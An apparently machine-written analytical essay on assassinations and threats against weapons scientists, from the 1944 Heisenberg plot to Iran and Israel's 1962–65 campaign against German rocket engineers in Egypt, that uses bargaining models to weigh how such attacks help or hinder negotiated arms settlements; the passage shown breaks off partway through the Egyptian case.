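# Attacks on Weapons Scientists and AI Researchers, and Their Effect on Negotiated Settlements

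## What counts as an attack on researchers, and how its effect on talks can be judged

A state engages in scientist targeting when it captures, threatens, injures or kills scientists to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark set out this definition in June 2025 in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. They have gathered nearly 100 instances since 1944 and attribute them to at least four countries: the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. Individuals acting alone have also attacked or threatened people who develop artificial intelligence (AI). These acts fall outside the definition because no state is behind them, but they raise some of the same questions.

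It is much harder to judge how such violence affects the chance of a negotiated settlement than whether it slows a weapons programme. An American plan from the Second World War shows why.

### The plan to seize Heisenberg

In the autumn of 1942 the physicist Victor Weisskopf talked with his colleague Hans Bethe about Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist still working in Germany. Weisskopf then wrote a letter proposing to kidnap Heisenberg in Switzerland. He sent it to Robert Oppenheimer, who had just taken charge of theoretical work for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In *Overview*, William Tobey (2020) describes what happened next, relying on Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*. Officials ignored the idea at first.

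They took it up again because of a sketch that Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, brought with him when he escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. Heisenberg had given it to him two years before. Bohr thought it showed a weapon, though it most likely showed a reactor. Oppenheimer gave a formal assurance that the device would not work as a bomb, but Bohr still persuaded General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that the Germans had a bomb programme. Groves turned to the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency. By February 1944 its officers were planning to kidnap Heisenberg in Switzerland, parachute with him into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine there. They were to kill him if the Germans were about to catch them.

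The OSS dropped the kidnapping schemes before it had found Heisenberg. In November 1944 it learned that he would visit Zurich, and it sent Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher, to hear him lecture. Accounts of Berg's orders differ. In Tobey's version, he was to put Heisenberg out of action if he heard evidence that a German bomb was close to completion. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, any indication that the Germans were working on a bomb was enough. Either way, Berg had to decide alone, and he was poorly qualified to do so. Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover* cites a biographer who says that Berg's German was rusty and that he had no formal training in physics. He heard nothing alarming at the lecture on 18 December 1944. At a dinner later that week he heard Heisenberg lament that Germany was losing the war, and the Americans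 then lost interest in killing Heisenberg.

Heisenberg was not building a bomb. The historian Mark Walker recounts that the German army had judged that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and had passed the project to a civilian agency. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, go further and argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. They put the budget of the whole German nuclear effort at about 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars. By their account, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had concluded by June 1942 that a bomb was futile, a few months before Weisskopf wrote his letter.

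There were reasons to fear a German bomb in 1942. Walker judges that the two countries' projects were comparable until that summer, and Heisenberg had told German leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium would make explosives of unimaginable effect. The fear is harder to defend in 1944. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) shows from the documents that British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no significant progress. In late November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Allied mission that followed the armies to collect German research, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to get one in a reasonable time. Berg went to Zurich about three weeks later. Groves seems to have stayed unconvinced until the spring of 1945. His rule, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History,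 was to assume a full German effort until he had positive knowledge to the contrary, so a lack of evidence could never clear anyone. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping idea may have made some sense in 1942 but made none by 1944.

Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg or under him, and Tobey finds that they tended to overestimate his part in the German work, perhaps because they knew him personally.

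If Berg had fired, he also could not have spoiled talks about a German bomb, because nobody was holding any or intended to. At Casablanca in January 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had resolved to accept only unconditional surrender. According to the University of Groningen's *The Politics of War*, Roosevelt insisted on the term to assure the Allied peoples that nobody would negotiate a separate peace. The case is useful as an extreme. Later attackers also acted on partial knowledge of what a scientist was doing, and often when diplomacy was stalled or absent, but the record of either was seldom so clear.

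### Four effects that are easy to confuse

A negotiated outcome is either an agreement that limits a weapons programme or a step towards that agreement, such as opening talks, accepting terms, letting inspectors in or keeping to what was signed. Steps are included because full agreements are rare and because counting only signed agreements would miss some effects of an attack. For example, a killing might lead to inspectors losing access even though the treaty remains formally intact.

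People who argue over whether an attack "worked" usually mean whether it slowed the programme. Tobey thinks attacks can at most delay a nuclear weapons programme, because it involves hundreds of key people and can replace a few. Wellerstein (2012), in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, is less sure. He argues that an organisation's structure matters more than its size, since a few central people may know things that nobody has written down. If Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had been killed in 1943 or 1944, he suggests, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by August 1945. The same deaths in 1941, or in July 1945, might have made little difference. This is a thought experiment, and Wellerstein says he has no idea whether the Iranian scientists who died were as central. Still, it shows that no single figure for "delay per scientist" could hold across programmes,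 or even across the years of one programme.

An attack can strengthen a government's wish to have the weapon. Jordan and Whitlark warn that a public that sees dead scientists as martyrs may rally to its government, which may then redouble its efforts. An attack also reveals information. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Furman's Interview*, recorded in 2008, Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for Groves, said it was probably a good idea that nobody carried out the Heisenberg plot. He thought the killing would have shown the Germans how important an atomic bomb was and might have pointed them to the American one. His remark is weak evidence of what Germany would have done, because he was speaking more than sixty years later about an operation in which he had no part. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would be strongest where the target government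 had not yet decided to build anything.

A government's willingness to talk depends on more than how much it wants the weapon. It may badly want a bomb but still bargain because it wants relief from sanctions more, or it may have little interest in a bomb but refuse to meet people it blames for murder. Tobey's list of the disadvantages of killing scientists includes the hostility and mistrust it creates among officials on the other side.

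Attacks can also make a deal harder to verify, even when both governments want one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and records, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure material, but they also need to learn who does what in a programme and speak with those people. Tobey compares the job to assembling a mosaic and reckons that without access to individuals the inspectors would lack half the tiles. A state that has lost scientists to assassins has a reason, or at least an excuse, to withhold names. The Iranian cases also require some background on enrichment. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to under 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The two isotopes differ in mass by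 little more than 1%, as Popp and colleagues explain, so a plant has to repeat the separation many times. Each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 142 kilograms of uranium-238 in natural uranium, 19 kilograms at 5% enrichment, about 0.7 at 60% and about 0.1 at 90%. A country that holds uranium at 60%, as Iran did by 2025, has therefore already removed nearly all the uranium-238 it needs to remove to reach weapons grade.

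These effects can conflict. Suppose a killing delays a programme by a year, giving diplomats another year to reach a deal. If the government responds by hiding its staff from inspectors, any deal they reach in that year will be harder to check, and the other side may decline to sign it. The delay alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the attack helped the talks.

### Why "talks failed after the killing" proves little

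Judging an attack by what happened to the talks afterwards can give a distorted view of its effect, because attackers do not choose their moments at random. In *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, Tobey (2012) calls such plots products of desperation, in which a nation tries to kill another's scientists because it sees no diplomatic or military option against a threat to its existence. If he is right, there is a selection effect, with attacks clustering in disputes where talks were likely to fail anyway.

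Attacks can appear to prevent agreements when attackers strike mostly where diplomacy is already likely to fail, and an invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose diplomacy is promising in ten of twenty disputes over weapons programmes, and six of those ten will end in agreement. It is nearly hopeless in the other ten, and only one of those will. Attackers strike in eight of the hopeless disputes and two of the promising ones, but the attacks have no effect on the outcomes. On average, two of the ten disputes with an attack will end in a deal, compared with five of the ten without. An observer who compared only these totals would wrongly conclude that killing scientists cuts the chance of agreement by more than half.

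Tobey mostly infers the desperation claim. He had one early case with a good documentary record, the plot against Heisenberg, and by then a world war had already ruled out diplomacy. He did not know who sponsored the Iranian killings, so he inferred the sponsors' reasoning from what a sensible government would have to believe before ordering them. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his warning that killings damage negotiations, since hopeless talks leave little to damage. He partly concedes this for Iran, writing that it was not clear a negotiated solution "is or ever was possible", although Iran did accept a nuclear agreement in 2015.

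Attackers act because they believe diplomacy is hopeless, and they can be wrong, as Groves was about the German bomb. The worse they are at judging the prospects of talks, the weaker the selection effect, because their attacks are spread more evenly across promising and hopeless disputes.

The bias could also run the other way. Wellerstein, writing in 2012 after another killing in Iran, wondered whether its real purpose was to discourage diplomacy or provoke a war. He called this wild speculation, and he had no evidence for it. But an attacker with that aim would strike when talks were going well. Comparing those talks with ordinary disputes would then make the attack look less harmful than it was, because the talks it wrecked had been more likely than most to succeed.

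Secrecy makes motives hard to establish. Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the killings before 2012, and all three denied it. Sometimes it is unclear whether there was an attack at all. Ardeshire Hassanpour, a physicist at Iran's Isfahan uranium plant, died in January 2007 of what reports called gas poisoning, which may have been an industrial accident. The effect on talks depends on whom the target government blames, rightly or wrongly. If it blames a country it is negotiating with, the attack may damage the talks directly. If it blames a third party, it may keep negotiating and demand that the other side restrain that party.

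When a state openly claims an attack, there is no doubt about who did it, but the attack's effect on talks tends to be hard to separate from that of other events. In June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists and claimed responsibility at once, while also bombing nuclear facilities, air defences and energy infrastructure. Shortly before, the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran had responded by announcing a third enrichment site, and talks with the United States had so far produced no agreement. Iran's later actions therefore cannot be attributed to the scientists' deaths alone.

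An attack's effect on talks can still be judged, but every case needs the same four tests. The first is where talks stood before the attack: whether the parties were meeting, what they had already agreed, and whether either had walked away. Without that baseline, a later collapse cannot be attributed to the attack.

The next step is to examine what changed within weeks and then within years, because the short-term and long-term effects can differ. A government may walk out of a meeting to satisfy its public and quietly return months later, or it may keep negotiating while inspectors' access shrinks month by month.

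Participants' statements are the closest thing to direct evidence of motive, but they need careful reading. Fereydoon Abbasi, who survived a bombing in Tehran in 2010 and later headed Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, told the IAEA's general conference in September 2011 that the agency should "clear its name" of helping to prepare the killings. His anger was surely real, but he was also an official with an interest in discrediting inspectors, and he offered no evidence. A private record from the time, or an admission against the speaker's own interest, would be stronger evidence than a speech like his.

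The last test is whether something else could explain the change. If new sanctions, an election or an air raid in the same weeks would have produced the same result without the killing, the killing may have made no difference.

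## Why an attack might make a settlement easier or harder

An attack might make a settlement easier. The argument for this starts with why governments go to war instead of settling. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that can foresee roughly how it would end should be able to agree on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) found two explanations convincing for why they sometimes fail to. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one side will later be strong enough to break the deal and cannot credibly promise not to.

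### The commitment problem

Fearon's model of preventive war, meaning a war begun now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, has a rising state and a declining one. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war gets its way from then on. The rising state wants to avoid a war while it is weak, so it can offer the declining state everything in dispute today. But it cannot promise to be modest tomorrow. Once it is stronger it will demand as much as its rival will bear, and its rival knows this. The declining state therefore attacks whenever

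δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the damage a war does to the declining state, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much both states care about the next period compared with this one. When they care about both almost equally, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. The declining state suffers the war's damage once, but without a war it would get less in every later period, so even a moderate shift in power can give it reason to fight a very destructive war.

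In this model, no state misreads another. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not think its rival is evil or expect an attack. Reassurances about intentions therefore do not help, but a limit on the rival's strength could. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or restricting the sources of its new power. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example, because a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A treaty that caps a weapons programme limits a state's power in the same way, provided the cap holds.

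Fearon is cautious about how often this logic starts wars by itself. German leaders in July 1914 feared Russia's growing military power, yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria do what it wanted to Serbia. He concludes that fear of decline, combined with other causes, made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

If a commitment problem is blocking a settlement in a dispute over weapons, the parties are likely to argue about how many years a limit lasts, which equipment stays in place, and what happens when the limit expires. If they mostly haggle over what each side gets in return for concessions now, something else is probably preventing a settlement.

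### How a limited attack could make room for a deal

Most bargaining models give a state only two choices, war or peace. Kenkel and Schram (2023) object that this leaves out the sanctions, cyberattacks, drone strikes and other measures that governments use in between. Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, uses the term "hassling" for limited force that slows a rival's rise without full war. In *Hassling* (2021), he argues that when a rival's rise has ruled out every peaceful bargain, hassling can prevent a preventive war and leave the states involved better off. The attack reduces the coming shift in power, which the declining state may then be able to accept.

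In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state's chance of winning a war is 0.7 now but will fall to 0.3 in the second period. The winner of a war now would keep the prize in both periods, and a war in either period would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War now is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. War in the second period would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the declining state, so its rival would have no reason to offer more than that. The declining state fights now because peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is less than 1.3.

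The war leaves both states worse off. The rising state gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from it. To avoid the war, the rising state would hand over an extra 0.1 in the second period, because it would still have 0.7. But when the second period comes, it will have no reason to hand over the extra 0.1, and the declining state knows this.

Now suppose the declining state can carry out an attack that costs each side 0.05 and raises its later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. Its rival must then offer it 0.4 in the second period, so peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 1.35 to the declining state. That is more than the 1.3 it would get from war, so a deal is possible. The rising state also does better than in a war, because even if it gives up the whole first-period prize, it ends with 0.55 instead of 0.5.

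If the programme can easily replace the scientists, the attack may raise the later figure only to 0.32. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.22 − 0.05 = 1.17, so the declining state still prefers war. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the figure reaches 0.45, which means the attack has to undo more than a third of the coming shift in power. An attack that raised the figure to 0.40 would do real damage to the programme, but war would still follow.

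An attack that helped in this way would delay the programme meaningfully, and the attacking government would then shelve its plans for war or accept terms it had earlier refused. The improvement might also wear off. The programme never recovers in the example because there are only two periods, but real programmes do. Israel sabotaged Iraq's nuclear programme but still faced the decision to bomb the Osirak reactor in 1981, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. If a settlement holds only because the programme is delayed, the attacker would be expected to start threatening war again as the programme catches up.

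Schram's own cases give the theory mixed support. They are Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor that Syria was building, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The Syrian strike did not lead to a war between the two countries. In Iraq and Ukraine, the hassling state later launched a full invasion. Hassling may have postponed those wars, which is compatible with Schram's argument, but it did not remove the reasons for them. None of these operations mainly targeted scientists. Killing scientists counts as hassling only if it weakens the programme, and most people on a large staff are easier to replace than a reactor.

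### What the example leaves out

The two states in the example care only about the prize and the costs, but real governments also get angry. After the successful attack, the two sides together are only 0.1 better off with a deal than with a war. If the rising state's leaders count any concession to people they regard as murderers as a loss of more than 0.1, no deal will be acceptable to both sides. Anger is likely to be directed at someone, so a government that refuses terms from the state it blames but would accept similar terms from a mediator is probably angry. If it has recalculated its interests instead, it should refuse those terms from anyone. Anger is also likely to fade, unless new attacks renew it.

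Fearon also leaves out domestic politics by deliberately treating each state as a single actor, but leaders have to answer to publics, parliaments and security services. In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter report Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's argument that democratic leaders may choose crude but visible responses to terrorist attacks because voters cannot see intelligence sharing or the infiltration of a terrorist cell. A government that has lost scientists faces a similar temptation, and this may be true outside democracies too. Assigning bodyguards is a sensible precaution, but the public is more likely to notice the expulsion of inspectors. If domestic pressure is shaping the response, public gestures will be harsher than private contacts, and a law passed after the killing may constrain negotiators who would have preferred to continue.

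The example assumes a single attack. Its most serious omission is that the rising state in a real dispute can't be sure the attacker would keep a promise to stop. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that successful coercion requires both a credible threat to punish defiance and a credible assurance of restraint if the target complies. If the rising state expects to lose more than 0.1 to further attacks even after it concedes, it gains nothing by conceding.

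These two requirements can conflict. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this the "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more believable can make the promise of restraint less believable. He writes that strong states succeed only a third of the time when they try to coerce others, and argues that they often fail because the target expects to suffer even if it gives in. A killing in the target's capital is about as convincing a threat as a state can make, which also makes it hard to follow with a convincing promise to stop. Secrecy makes this worse, because a government that denies the killing cannot easily promise to stop.

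Giving up a weapons programme also leaves the target less able to resist the next demand. Fearon describes a similar problem over territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, in large part because the Finns feared Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid.

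Assurance can still work, however. Pauly told Harvard's Belfer Center that he chose to study nuclear programmes because they should be the hardest cases for it, and that states strike bargains over them anyway. When fear of further attacks is the obstacle to a settlement, the target will ask for a halt to attacks or a guarantee against them, and will keep asking after the technical limits are settled. If talks start moving as soon as it gets one, that is good evidence that fear was the obstacle.

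### When being good at hassling makes things worse

A government decides how hard to push a weapons programme partly by considering how others will respond, a choice the discussion so far has left out. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) models this choice. The rising state picks a level of investment without knowing exactly how able or willing its rival is to hassle it. The rival then accepts the investment, hassles or goes to war. Schram found that becoming visibly better at hassling can leave the rival worse off, in two ways.

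Better tools for limited conflict can embolden the rising state. In one of his numerical examples, the rising state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival finds hassling difficult and an 80% chance that it finds it easy. It begins by investing 0.625 on the model's scale, the most it can invest without either kind of rival going to war. Then hassling becomes a little easier for the first kind of rival and much easier for the second. A rival that can hassle easily will tolerate a far larger programme before it goes to war, because it can hassle instead. The rising state now does best by investing 0.825 and accepting a 20% chance of war, where before there was none.

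Better hassling can also make the attacker predictable. A rival who cannot tell whether a state will turn to sabotage or invasion next may hold back. If everybody can see that the state has excellent means of sabotage, the rival will expect sabotage, and the state can no longer bluff about invading. In Schram's numerical example of this case, investment rises from 0.625 to 0.70 and the attacker has to hassle more, although war never breaks out.

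These results hold only under certain conditions. Schram notes that if a state could wreck every rival programme with almost no loss to itself, its rivals might never start one. He also doubts that many states could do this, because determined governments will make huge sacrifices and look for countermeasures.

Schram's main historical evidence is Iraq. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Iraq had turned away inspectors. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interviewer that he could have absorbed another American strike, and that he thought this less dangerous than letting inspectors expose Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. Saddam was a captive by then and had reasons to distort his account, but Schram also cites a recorded conversation in which an adviser told him that the Americans would prefer air strikes to sending troops. Together these make it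 plausible that skill at limited strikes weakened the threat of invasion. The case fits the model imperfectly, because Iraq was hiding the state of its armaments, not building the weapons that Washington feared. Schram treats the refusal of inspections as the "investment", and he accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at hassling.

The worry about attacks on scientists is that a government will come to see assassination as the worst that will happen and decide it can bear the losses. The best evidence of emboldening would be private records showing that officials took a bolder step because they predicted a limited response. Predictability should instead produce a programme that expands until its leaders expect further expansion to bring war, and then stops.

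### Limited conflict, the spoils of war and trust

*Hassling as Money Burning* offers another argument for limited conflict, one that does not depend on slowing the rival down. It argues that hassling, or low-level fighting, can make victory in a big war less attractive. If the hassling would continue even after such a war, the winner would inherit a damaged prize, so a declining state has less reason to start one. On this view, states may sensibly keep up a damaging and inconclusive conflict because agreeing to end it might lead to something worse.

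This mechanism fits border clashes or support for rebels better than it fits the killing of scientists. A state that fights to stop a weapons programme does not want to take the programme over, so killing a few physicists barely reduces the value of winning. For the mechanism to apply, both sides would have to expect the harassment to continue after a war, and leaders would have to give that expectation as a reason for not invading.

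The other argument is about trust. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper, Schram and Yoder study a rising state and a declining one, where only the rising state knows whether their goals conflict. The rising state chooses how far to challenge the existing order, and the declining state can do nothing, respond in a limited way ("hassling"), or go to war. Schram and Yoder found that when limited responses are available, war does not occur, and the rising state can hold back to show that its goals are compatible. In the earlier *Hedging for Better Bets*, Brandon Yoder made a related argument for limited containment, that it helps a declining state learn what a rising one wants.

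Restraint can send this message only if the other side responds to it. If scientists are killed whether their government expands or freezes its programme, freezing brings no reward and the declining state learns little from it. The trust argument therefore supports keeping limited force available much more than it supports any particular killing. Evidence for the argument would be a case in which the target state made a visible sacrifice by cutting its programme, the attacks then paused, and both sides took further steps. Attacks that continued through a freeze would count against it.

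### What an attack does inside the target state

Tobey sees some advantages for the attacker besides delay. An attack may frighten other scientists away from the programme, and because the attacker can deny it, it may seem less provocative than an air raid and carry less risk of retaliation. Fear among scientists would show in resignations, unfilled posts and students choosing other subjects.

He thinks the drawbacks are larger, starting with the difficulty of choosing the right people. A person's past work for a programme matters less than whether they have the skills it will need for its next problem, which outsiders can rarely know. In a mature programme, the technicians who run the machines may be harder to spare than a famous physicist. An attacker that guesses wrong provokes its rival and gains almost no time, much like the case in the example where the later chance of winning rose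 only to 0.32.

Tobey warns that a government that withholds names from inspectors after a killing could go on to use the deaths as a pretext for suspending cooperation altogether. The restrictions it imposes help to distinguish fear from pretext. A government worried about its scientists would withhold names and refuse interviews but could still let inspectors weigh uranium and check seals. If it takes down cameras in a hall full of machines, it has a motive other than protecting people.

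An attack also makes the programme more secretive, because people talk less when a leak can get a colleague killed. Tobey considers this a significant problem because export controls, diplomacy and military planning all depend on knowing how far a programme has got. Secrecy also adds to the other obstacle to agreement that Fearon identified, private information. An outside government has to make more assumptions when it knows less, and it will demand stricter terms as a result. After an attack, one would expect intelligence estimates of the programme to have wider ranges and to disagree more, and negotiators to ask for broader inspections.

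The mistrust Tobey describes among officials is close to anger but can outlast it. A diplomat who is no longer furious may still believe that anything he reveals will end up on a target list. Evidence of mistrust would be officials demanding guarantees or neutral intermediaries, and refusing to share details they once gave freely.

An attack on one side's scientists can provoke retaliation that leads the other side to leave the talks. Tobey gives the example of an alleged Iranian plot to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington, which he thought might make it harder for American policymakers to pursue a negotiated solution. This sequence is easy to recognise if the retaliation comes between the killing and the breakdown of talks, and if the party that walks out cites the retaliation as its reason.

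Jordan and Whitlark write for Georgia Tech that attacks on scientists aim to disrupt a country's knowledge base and the continuity of its expertise. They also warn of martyrdom, which can leave the target with a larger programme. In the worked example, suppose the larger programme lowers the declining state's later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.25. The best peace is then worth 1 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 1.10 to that state, further below the 1.3 it expects from war. State funerals and streets named after physicists are weak evidence that martyrdom has enlarged a programme, because governments can stage them. Bigger budgets, more recruits and the open repeal of earlier limits would be stronger evidence.

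An attack can make a settlement harder to reach by killing someone who knows how to limit a weapon as well as build one. Negotiators need experts who can tell them which concessions would do little harm and which would cripple a research reactor, and inspectors need someone who can explain an old experiment or a missing drum of material. When such a person dies, the government may become unable to answer questions that it would have been willing to answer. This is an inference from how inspections work, and it will be hard to prove, because a government that wants to withhold answers can also use the death as an excuse. A government that really could not answer would hand over the expert's papers and make deputies available for interview. The technical sessions would also probably slow down while the political ones continued as before.

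### Spoilers, and attacks by a third party

Some attackers may want the talks to fail. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000), a study of civil wars, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. By this definition, spoilers exist only once there is a peace process, which means that at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a full agreement. A state that kills scientists when nobody is negotiating is therefore not a spoiler.

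Stedman separates inside spoilers, who sign an agreement and then fail to carry out key obligations, from outside spoilers, who stay out of the process or are shut out of it. Insiders tend to rely on stealth because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. Outsiders tend to use open violence, and a favourite tactic is assassinating moderates who support a negotiated peace. Both types can appear in disputes over weapons. A state that has no seat at the talks and tries to wreck them by killing the other side's scientists is an outside spoiler, even if it acts in secret. A government that signed an agreement reluctantly and then uses a killing as an excuse to stop complying behaves like an inside spoiler. Stedman wrote about factions within a country, but GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a summary of an article on the subject, applies the term more widely and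 includes governments among potential spoilers.

Kydd and Walter explain that attackers can spoil a settlement without defeating anyone, by persuading one side that the moderates on the other side will not, or cannot, keep to a deal. In November 1979 Iran's relatively moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, met the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and photographers caught them shaking hands. Three days later Iranian radicals seized fifty-two Americans in Tehran. Kydd and Walter argue that the radicals acted because they feared relations with the United States would improve.

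An attack does the most damage to a peace process when the victims think the moderates could have prevented it. This is the main finding of Kydd and Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), which combines a game-theoretic model with the Israeli–Palestinian case. Victims who see the moderates as strong take an attack as a sign that the moderates chose not to stop it. If the moderates seem weak, the victims learn little from the attack about what the moderates want, and the peace process is more likely to survive.

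The same reasoning explains how an attack by a third party can destroy trust between two governments that are both negotiating honestly. Suppose a state is in talks with a rival, and the rival's ally kills some of the state's scientists. The state has to decide whether the rival ordered the attack, allowed it or failed to prevent it. To use invented numbers, suppose the state initially thought there was a 70% chance that the rival was sincere. It believes that a sincere rival with firm control over its ally would let such an attack happen 10% of the time, and an insincere one 50% of the time. After the attack, the chance that the rival is sincere drops to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15), or about 32%. If the state instead believes that the rival has little control, so that an attack would happen 45% of the time even if the rival were sincere, its estimate drops only to about 68%. Kydd and Walter had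 extremists within one community in mind, not allied states, but the example shows why a powerful country's denial may fail to convince, since the closer it is to the attacker, the harder it is to believe that it knew nothing or could do nothing.

If the attacker meant to spoil the talks, attacks should tend to cluster around moments of progress, such as the days before a signing, and become less frequent when the talks stall on their own. But a third party that only wanted to slow the programme can destroy trust just as thoroughly. A target that had lost trust in the state it is negotiating with would demand that this state condemn the attack or restrain its ally, and would react more harshly the more influence it thinks the state has over that ally.

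Spoilers often fail, and Stedman found that the outcome depended crucially on what outside powers did to protect the process. He also found that the right response depended on what the spoiler wanted. A spoiler with limited aims may accept an agreement that meets its central demand, whereas one that wants total power has to be defeated or sidelined. In Cambodia the organisers set an election date and went ahead without the Khmer Rouge, which Stedman compares to a train leaving on time whether or not everyone has boarded. Negotiators in a weapons dispute could similarly fix the date of their next meeting before an attack happens and keep to it afterwards. That would be harder if the attacker were an ally whose help one of them needed to enforce the deal.

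## German rocket scientists in Egypt, 1962–1965

In 1963 the United States tried to persuade Egypt and Israel not to acquire long-range missiles and nuclear weapons. Over the previous year Israeli agents had been killing and threatening the German engineers who built Egypt's rockets. The proposal therefore came to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, from a country friendly with the attackers, which gave him a possible reason to refuse it.

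### A programme that ran on foreign contracts

In July 1962 Egypt fired four rockets and paraded about twenty more through Cairo. The display surprised the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which had dismissed earlier reports as bravado, according to *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022). Oren draws on an internal Mossad history written in 1982.

Germans from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, including the engineer Wolfgang Pilz, developed the rockets. They felt underused at home, and in 1959 they offered to recruit a team for Nasser. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Ronen Bergman's book *Rise and Kill First*, gives the number of recruits as about 35 and describes huge salaries and luxurious quarters. American analysts counted only 10 to 15 German scientists and engineers working on the missiles, with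 the other Germans in Egypt working on aircraft, jet engines or civilian projects.

That count comes from the National Intelligence Estimate *The Advanced Weapons Programs of the UAR and Israel* (1963). The UAR, or United Arab Republic, was Egypt's official name at the time. The estimate called the missile effort "totally dependent on outside assistance" and judged that Egypt could not carry it out in the foreseeable future if the West Germans withdrew. Even with their help, the larger rocket might carry only 500 pounds about 200 nautical miles, with poor accuracy, and Egypt had no way to make a nuclear warhead for it.

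Israel's leaders thought the program was much more dangerous. In August 1962 the Mossad copied an order in which Pilz listed the materials for 900 missiles. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked on the project, said the rockets were meant to carry radioactive waste. The American analysts believed that neither Egypt nor Israel could produce radiological weapons. They also doubted that the Israelis fully believed their own claims, but they took the attempts to frighten the Germans away as a sign of real fear.

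### Operation Damocles and the quarrel over Bonn

Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, decided to kidnap or kill the Germans. In September 1962 his agents abducted Heinz Krug, who ran the group's purchasing company in Munich. Krug answered his interrogators' questions for months and volunteered to go home and work for the Mossad. Harel had him shot, because Krug might have gone to the police. That November, bombs mailed to Egypt killed five Egyptians and wounded Pilz's secretary. Tobey also lists a failed attempt to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on the German V-2 rocket, and a campaign of threatening messages.

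The campaign became public in March 1963, when Swiss police arrested an Israeli agent, Joseph Ben-Gal, and Joklik, who had changed sides. The two had been pressuring the daughter of one of the scientists, Paul Goercke, to get her father out of Egypt. Harel leaked anti-German stories to the press, which brought him into conflict with his prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, who wanted good relations with West Germany. West German reparations were supporting the Israeli economy, and Ben-Gurion's deputy defence minister, Shimon Peres, had raised German money for the secret nuclear reactor at Dimona. Harel lost the argument and resigned before the end of the month.

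The first negotiations the attacks disturbed were Israel's own with West Germany. Harel told the Mossad's historians that he had not bothered Ben-Gurion with the operation, though he kept the foreign minister, Golda Meir, privately informed. It is hard to see how Ben-Gurion could have weighed the risk to his German policy. The damage did not last, and Israel and West Germany opened full diplomatic relations in May 1965.

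### Why the Germans left

By 1965 most of the rocket team had gone home. Oren calls the Mossad's part in the programme's failure "far from clear", and the agency's own historians were not sure that the operation had been worthwhile.

The timing fits poorly with the view that fear drove the Germans out. The best-known attacks fell between September 1962 and the arrests of March 1963, but they had caused no mass departure by May 1963. American analysts that month still found the Germans at work on the missiles, and thought Egypt might deploy a few by the middle of 1964 if the Germans stayed. Frightened scientists may, however, have needed a year to find other jobs.

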